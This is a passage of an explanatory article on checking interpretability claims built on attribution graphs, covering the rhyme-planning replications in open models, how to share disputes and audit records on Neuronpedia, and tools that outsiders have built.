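They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. The largest models in all three families had rhyme information on the newline, but only Gemma-3-27B used it. A "rabbit" feature on the newline would therefore not be enough to support the Haiku claim without interventions.

Jacopin stayed closer to the original method, using cross-layer transcoders for four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. At each position in turn, he suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for a different rhyme. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position. But in nearly every test, that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, and intervening at the newline had no effect. Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, though these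 effects were usually far smaller. So an effect at only one position is not by itself evidence of planning.

In those tests, the prompt already contained most of the last line, which left the model little to plan. Jacopin therefore ended the prompt at the newline and let the model write the whole line. With one set of transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the end of the line did not change to rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", where "around" was the added word and "about" kept the poem's original rhyme.

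These tests may have used the wrong kind of feature. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote directly, whereas the "green" feature in Haiku responds to the word "green" in many contexts. He says no tool could make attribution graphs with these transcoders on consumer hardware. However, circuit-tracer's PyPI page lists cross-layer transcoders of the same sizes for Gemma-2-2B, so someone with enough memory could probably make the graphs and look for planned words in them.

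His last experiment avoids the problem by using no transcoders. He replaced all of Gemma-2-2B's activations on the newline with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. The model used the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. This is strong evidence that Gemma-2-2B doesn't use the newline to plan rhymes in these poems. Jacopin says his results do not refute the original claim and imply nothing about Haiku.

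### What open models can tell us about Haiku

A failure in a small model is weak evidence against the Haiku claim because we would expect small models to fail even if the claim were true. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(result if Haiku plans) / P(result if Haiku doesn't plan)

Suppose a checker starts with a 50% probability that Haiku plans, and thinks a 2-billion-parameter model would fail the newline test with a probability of 95% if Haiku plans and 98% if it doesn't. If the small model fails, the odds that Haiku plans become 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so the probability falls only to 49%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a small change, because the small model would probably fail whether or not Haiku plans.

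The Gemma-3 results show that tests on small models can be misleading about larger ones. Patching the newline had no effect in the 12B model but a large effect in the 27B model. Someone who had tested only the models up to 12B would have concluded that Gemma-3 models do not use the newline.

Size is not the whole explanation either, since the 70B Llama model failed the same test. Differences in training or architecture must matter, but nobody has yet identified which ones. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size or enough about its training to say whether it should resemble Gemma-3-27B or the Llama model, so a success in Gemma-3-27B can't confirm the claim about Haiku. It does make the claim more believable, because it shows that ordinary training can produce a model that stores rhyme information on the newline and uses it later. If a checker started out 50% confident that Haiku plans, and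 thought this success three times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, their confidence would rise to 75%.

The success in Gemma-3-27B also concerns only part of the claim that Haiku picks a word and writes towards it. Patching changes the rhyme, but it doesn't show whether the newline represents specific words such as "rabbit" and "habit" or only their shared sound. It also doesn't show that the model chooses the earlier words in the line to suit the ending.

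A checker could test the missing parts by making attribution graphs of couplets in Gemma-3-27B. Per-layer transcoders for that model are available, but the work would take time and a large graphics card. The checker would look for features on the newline that represent particular rhyme words, swap one word for another with the same rhyme, and see whether the middle of the line changes to suit the new word. Because both words rhyme, the rhyme sound alone could not explain a change. If the line does change, the checker will have shown the whole mechanism claimed for Haiku in an open model, and anyone with the hardware could repeat the test.

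## Publishing a confirmation or a dispute that others can repeat

A checker who ran the couplet test on Gemma-3-27B would produce graphs, labels and a long list of intervention results. Neuronpedia can host the graphs and labels, but the checker has to publish the intervention results elsewhere, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

### Sharing a competing subgraph

A checker who disputes only the labels or groupings can open the author's link, change the pins and supernodes, and copy the new address. Both links open the same graph file, so any difference between the two diagrams comes from the annotations.

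For example, the Dallas link has this supernode:

`["Texas", "4_13154_9", "7_6861_9", "14_2268_9", "16_25_9", "19_7477_9", "20_15589_9"]`

Suppose a blind reader found that the two earliest features respond to Dallas but to no other Texan city (an invented result). The competing link would contain two supernodes instead:

`["Dallas", "4_13154_9", "7_6861_9"]`
`["Texas", "14_2268_9", "16_25_9", "19_7477_9", "20_15589_9"]`

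Anyone can compare the two addresses and see exactly what the dispute is about.

If the two people also pinned different nodes, they can compare how much each subgraph covers by using the replacement and completeness scores that Neuronpedia has displayed below the subgraph since November 2025. The comparison is fair only if the subgraphs are similar in size.

The checker should also keep a copy of the graph and its labels, because both can change. The "Info" button on the graph page has an option to download them together. The post that introduced this option also announced new machine-written labels for many of Gemma Scope's sparse autoencoder features.

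### Uploading a new graph

A dispute about the graph itself, for example one that a different set of transcoders would settle, does need a new graph. Lin gives two early examples of uploaded graphs, one of GPT-2 from Goodfire and one of the small model Gelu-4L from EleutherAI. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make sure the model has an entry on Neuronpedia. The name in the graph file must match that entry, and a checker can create a missing one through the site's API (its interface for programs) or Python library.
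2. Paste the file into the validator, correct the errors and fill in the optional fields it suggests.
3. Upload the file through the API or with the notebook that Lin provides. This probably requires an API key, which comes with a free account, since Neuronpedia requires one for uploading steering vectors.
4. Connect the feature details, which are the example texts and promoted tokens that readers see when they click on a node.
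5. Open the finished graph and click on several features to see whether their examples make sense. A wrong collection name or numbering can pass the validator.

A published check should take its feature details from a collection on Neuronpedia, which the checker may have to upload first, because files on a private server disappear when its owner stops paying for it. If the checker hosts the files instead, the server must allow public access from other websites, and each file must contain the feature's index and groups of example texts, with the feature's activation on every token. According to Neuronpedia's instructions, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses are optional, but a checker should include them because readers can't judge a "say Austin" label without them.

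A checker who generates hundreds of graphs may reach the API's usage limit. In June 2025 Lin offered a higher limit for free to researchers who asked by email.

### Where readers can find a disagreement

Someone who opens the link to the Dallas graph will probably not learn that another person disputes it. Neuronpedia's posts from June 2025 to April 2026 about graphs describe saving, sharing, steering, remixing and downloading, but none mentions comments, reviews or a version history. Later posts on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, are mostly about other tools, judging by their titles. The menu on the page for Hanna and colleagues' Dallas graph has filters for "Featured" and "Mine", but neither finds graphs that dispute the one on the screen.

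A graph can be featured on Neuronpedia without anyone having checked it. In June 2025 the site featured the Gemma-2-2B graphs from the circuit-tracer repository and the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper. Lin invited other users to email or message the staff if they wanted their own graphs featured. Neuronpedia doesn't appear to have announced a different procedure since then.

| What a dispute needs | What Neuronpedia offers | What a checker can do |
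|---|---|---|
| A reply beside the original | No announced comment feature | Link to the original in the new graph's description, and tell its author |
| Versions | Optional fields for the date and software | Use a new slug for every version |
| Review | Staff choose the featured graphs | Ask for review elsewhere |
| A lasting identifier | A slug for each graph | Archive the file and publish its checksum |
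| A way to find related work | A public map of resources | Add the check to the map |

A checksum is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. PyPI lists one for each file of Neuronpedia's Python library. A checker can calculate one for a graph file with one command and publish it too. An archive such as Zenodo can store the graph file and give it a DOI, a permanent identifier that papers can cite. The citation suggested on Neuronpedia's home page refers to the whole site and is dated 2023, so it can't replace a DOI for the graph.

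The map in the last row is Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, which opened as a public beta in April 2026. It groups tools, papers and replications by topic, and each entry has its own link. Anyone can submit an entry, and Lin and colleagues say it accepts notebooks, datasets and blog posts. For now, it is the best place on the site to list a dispute, although a listing isn't a review either.

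### What a saved end state loses

Researchers in visual analysis, who study how people explore data with interactive charts, have long worked on recording how an analyst reached a result. Heer, Mackinlay, Stolte and Agrawala built a history tool for Tableau, a program for charting databases (*Graphical Histories for Visualization*, 2008). The tool recorded the states of an analysis and showed them as thumbnails, so analysts could return to an earlier state or export the history for others.

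The record of how a result came about is called its provenance. Ragan, Endert, Sanyal and Chen (2016), in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, distinguish five types, and a shared graph preserves very little of most of them:

| Type of provenance | What it would cover for a graph | What the link and file keep |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Model, transcoders, settings and pruning | Some of it, if the author filled in the optional fields |
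| Visualization | The successive subgraphs | The one on the screen |
| Interaction | Every pin, regrouping and steering attempt | Nothing |
| Insight | What the author concluded along the way | The final labels |
| Rationale | Why the author chose this grouping or test | Only what the author wrote in the description |

Software could record the first three types automatically, but the author would mostly have to supply the other two. For instance, a complete log of clicks might include that someone moved a feature out of the Texas supernode, but not whether they moved it because a test failed or to make the diagram tidier.

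A reader who sees only an author's successful grouping, and not the failed attempts, will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Suppose an author tries 20 groupings, and each has a 5% chance of producing a striking intervention result by luck. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one lucky result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

A video can make a procedure easy to follow by showing its steps in order. Lin used one to show how to steer the Dallas graph with a California feature by searching for the feature, choosing its position, setting the strength and running the model. But a video may leave out failed attempts, and readers have to copy the settings by hand.

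### A record to publish with the link

According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), mechanistic interpretability has no standard system for auditing experiments. The paper argues that people in areas such as medical AI make little use of the field's findings because, without such a system, they can't certify that the findings are valid. It proposes that researchers develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing.

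*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) argues that reviewers who read only a paper's text end up judging how appealing its story is. It presents a framework that also runs the experiments, to catch errors that reading the text would miss. A check of an attribution graph should therefore come with code that someone else can run.

For a single graph, a short record is enough:

| Item | What to write down |
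|---|---|
| Claim | The exact sentence under test, its source and the original link |
| Predictions | What would count for and against the claim, with the date |
| Model | Name, revision and numerical precision |
| Transcoders | Collection, type, size and revision |
| Software | Library version and backend |
| Graph | Exact prompt, tokens, generation and pruning settings, and the file's checksum |
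| Labels | The blind reader's labels, what that reader saw, and every disagreement with the author |
| Interventions | Every run, including failures and controls |
| Changes of plan | Anything the checker decided after seeing results, with the reason |
| Code | A script or notebook that repeats the runs, with its random seeds |

The record should name the backend because the same version of circuit-tracer can run with or without NNSight.

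The entry for interventions is the one that people are most likely to shorten, and shortening it does the most damage. Here is an invented log for the Dallas prompt, where "Austin" starts at 44%:

| Run | Features | Multiplier | "Austin" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texas | 0 | 41% | Austin |
| 2 | Texas | −2 | 33% | Austin |
| 3 | Texas | −4 | 9% | Albany |
| 4 | Other features on "Dallas" | −4 | 12% | Sacramento |

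The other runs make run 3 a much less convincing confirmation than it appears on its own. Switching the Texas features off hardly changed the answer, and suppressing the other features had nearly the same effect as suppressing the Texas ones. A real log would also give each feature's layer, position, original value and new value, as well as the type of patching and its layer range.

The checker should also say which parts of the work were exploratory. Birardi does this in the 2025 paper on probe prompting and calls the results descriptive, meaning that they summarise the prompts studied and don't support statistical conclusions about other prompts. A pattern found while looking through a graph is a hypothesis until a test on new prompts supports it.

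Most of the record won't fit on the graph page, but a short summary can go in the file's description field: "We checked the Texas step in the linked graph using Gemma Scope transcoders and circuit-tracer 0.5.0. Of 14 interventions, 5 had results that went against prediction. The full log and code are at the DOI below." Readers who open the graph can then see that some predictions failed and where to find the details.

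Confirmations need the same record as disputes. If someone writes only "I got the same result", readers can't tell whether the person regenerated the graph, repeated the intervention or just opened the link and agreed with the labels.

### How much people use the graphs

Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the tools came out. By early August the total was over 7,000, according to Lindsey and colleagues. If nearly all the early graphs were made after the release, the rate fell from roughly 330 a day to about 40. Many people probably tried the tools when they were new and then stopped. The site's posts from November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 don't give a newer total, so current usage is unclear.

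Even an up-to-date count of generated graphs wouldn't show how many claims people have checked. Someone who enters a prompt and closes the page without studying the graph still adds one to the count. Testing the Dallas claim on 50 other cities adds 50 graphs but checks only one claim. The count may not include graphs that a checker generates on their own computer, and it doesn't change when a checker relabels an existing graph.

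A better measure would be the number of published claims for which someone other than the author has released their own labels or interventions. Neuronpedia doesn't appear to publish this number, and it would be hard to collect while checks are scattered across papers, blogs and social media.

### Tools that outsiders have built

The public graph files have made some reuse possible. Michael J. Kenney built circuit-motifs, a tool that loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and uses a method from systems biology to count small wiring patterns in it.

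Kenney ran the tool on 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and found that feedforward loops dominate. In a feedforward loop, node A feeds B and C, and B also feeds C. These loops are common partly because edges in an attribution graph only run forward, so any three nodes that all connect to one another must form one. They are informative only if they are more common than in random graphs whose edges also run forward. The project shows that people can reuse large numbers of graphs they didn't make, but it takes the nodes and edges as given, so it doesn't check whether a graph or its labels are right.

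NP-Feature-Compare, by Melissa Wessel, is simpler and more directly useful to a checker. It displays two Neuronpedia features side by side and gives the comparison its own link. A checker could use it to show readers why two features in a "Texas" supernode don't belong together.

Zach Goldfine's MechInterp-Replication is a harness, a set of code and instructions for repeating interpretability experiments on different models. The user asks a coding agent such as Claude Code to replicate a named paper on a chosen model and submit the results to the project's public repository. Small models can run on a laptop. Goldfine, who was still learning the field through an online curriculum, used the harness to produce a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts, testing six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

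That is an impressive amount of work for a newcomer, but it concerned emotion concepts, not an attribution graph. The harness itself also needs checking, and Lin and colleagues hope it will be benchmarked against replications done by hand. Without that comparison, a failed replication could mean that the paper is wrong, the agent made a mistake or the new model works differently. They also want the harness to produce notebooks so that others can rerun a replication quickly, and Neuronpedia plans to list its replications in Interpretability Explorer.

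### Whether a shared graph has led to a correction

No published claim seems to have been corrected or withdrawn because someone checked a shared attribution graph. This is only weak evidence that the claims are sound, because few people may be checking them, authors can change a web page without announcing it, and a dispute on social media is easy to miss.

The published disagreements appeared as new studies, such as Goodfire's on GPT-2 and Jacopin's on rhyme planning. Neither study led to a retraction or showed that a particular published graph was wrong.

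The mismatched transcoders and prompts in the Dallas paper would be a good subject for a first, minor correction. A checker should write to Hanna and colleagues before publishing a dispute, because they may immediately explain both mismatches. The correction would need only two sentences, one to name the transcoders behind the linked graph and one to identify the prompt that produced the chart.
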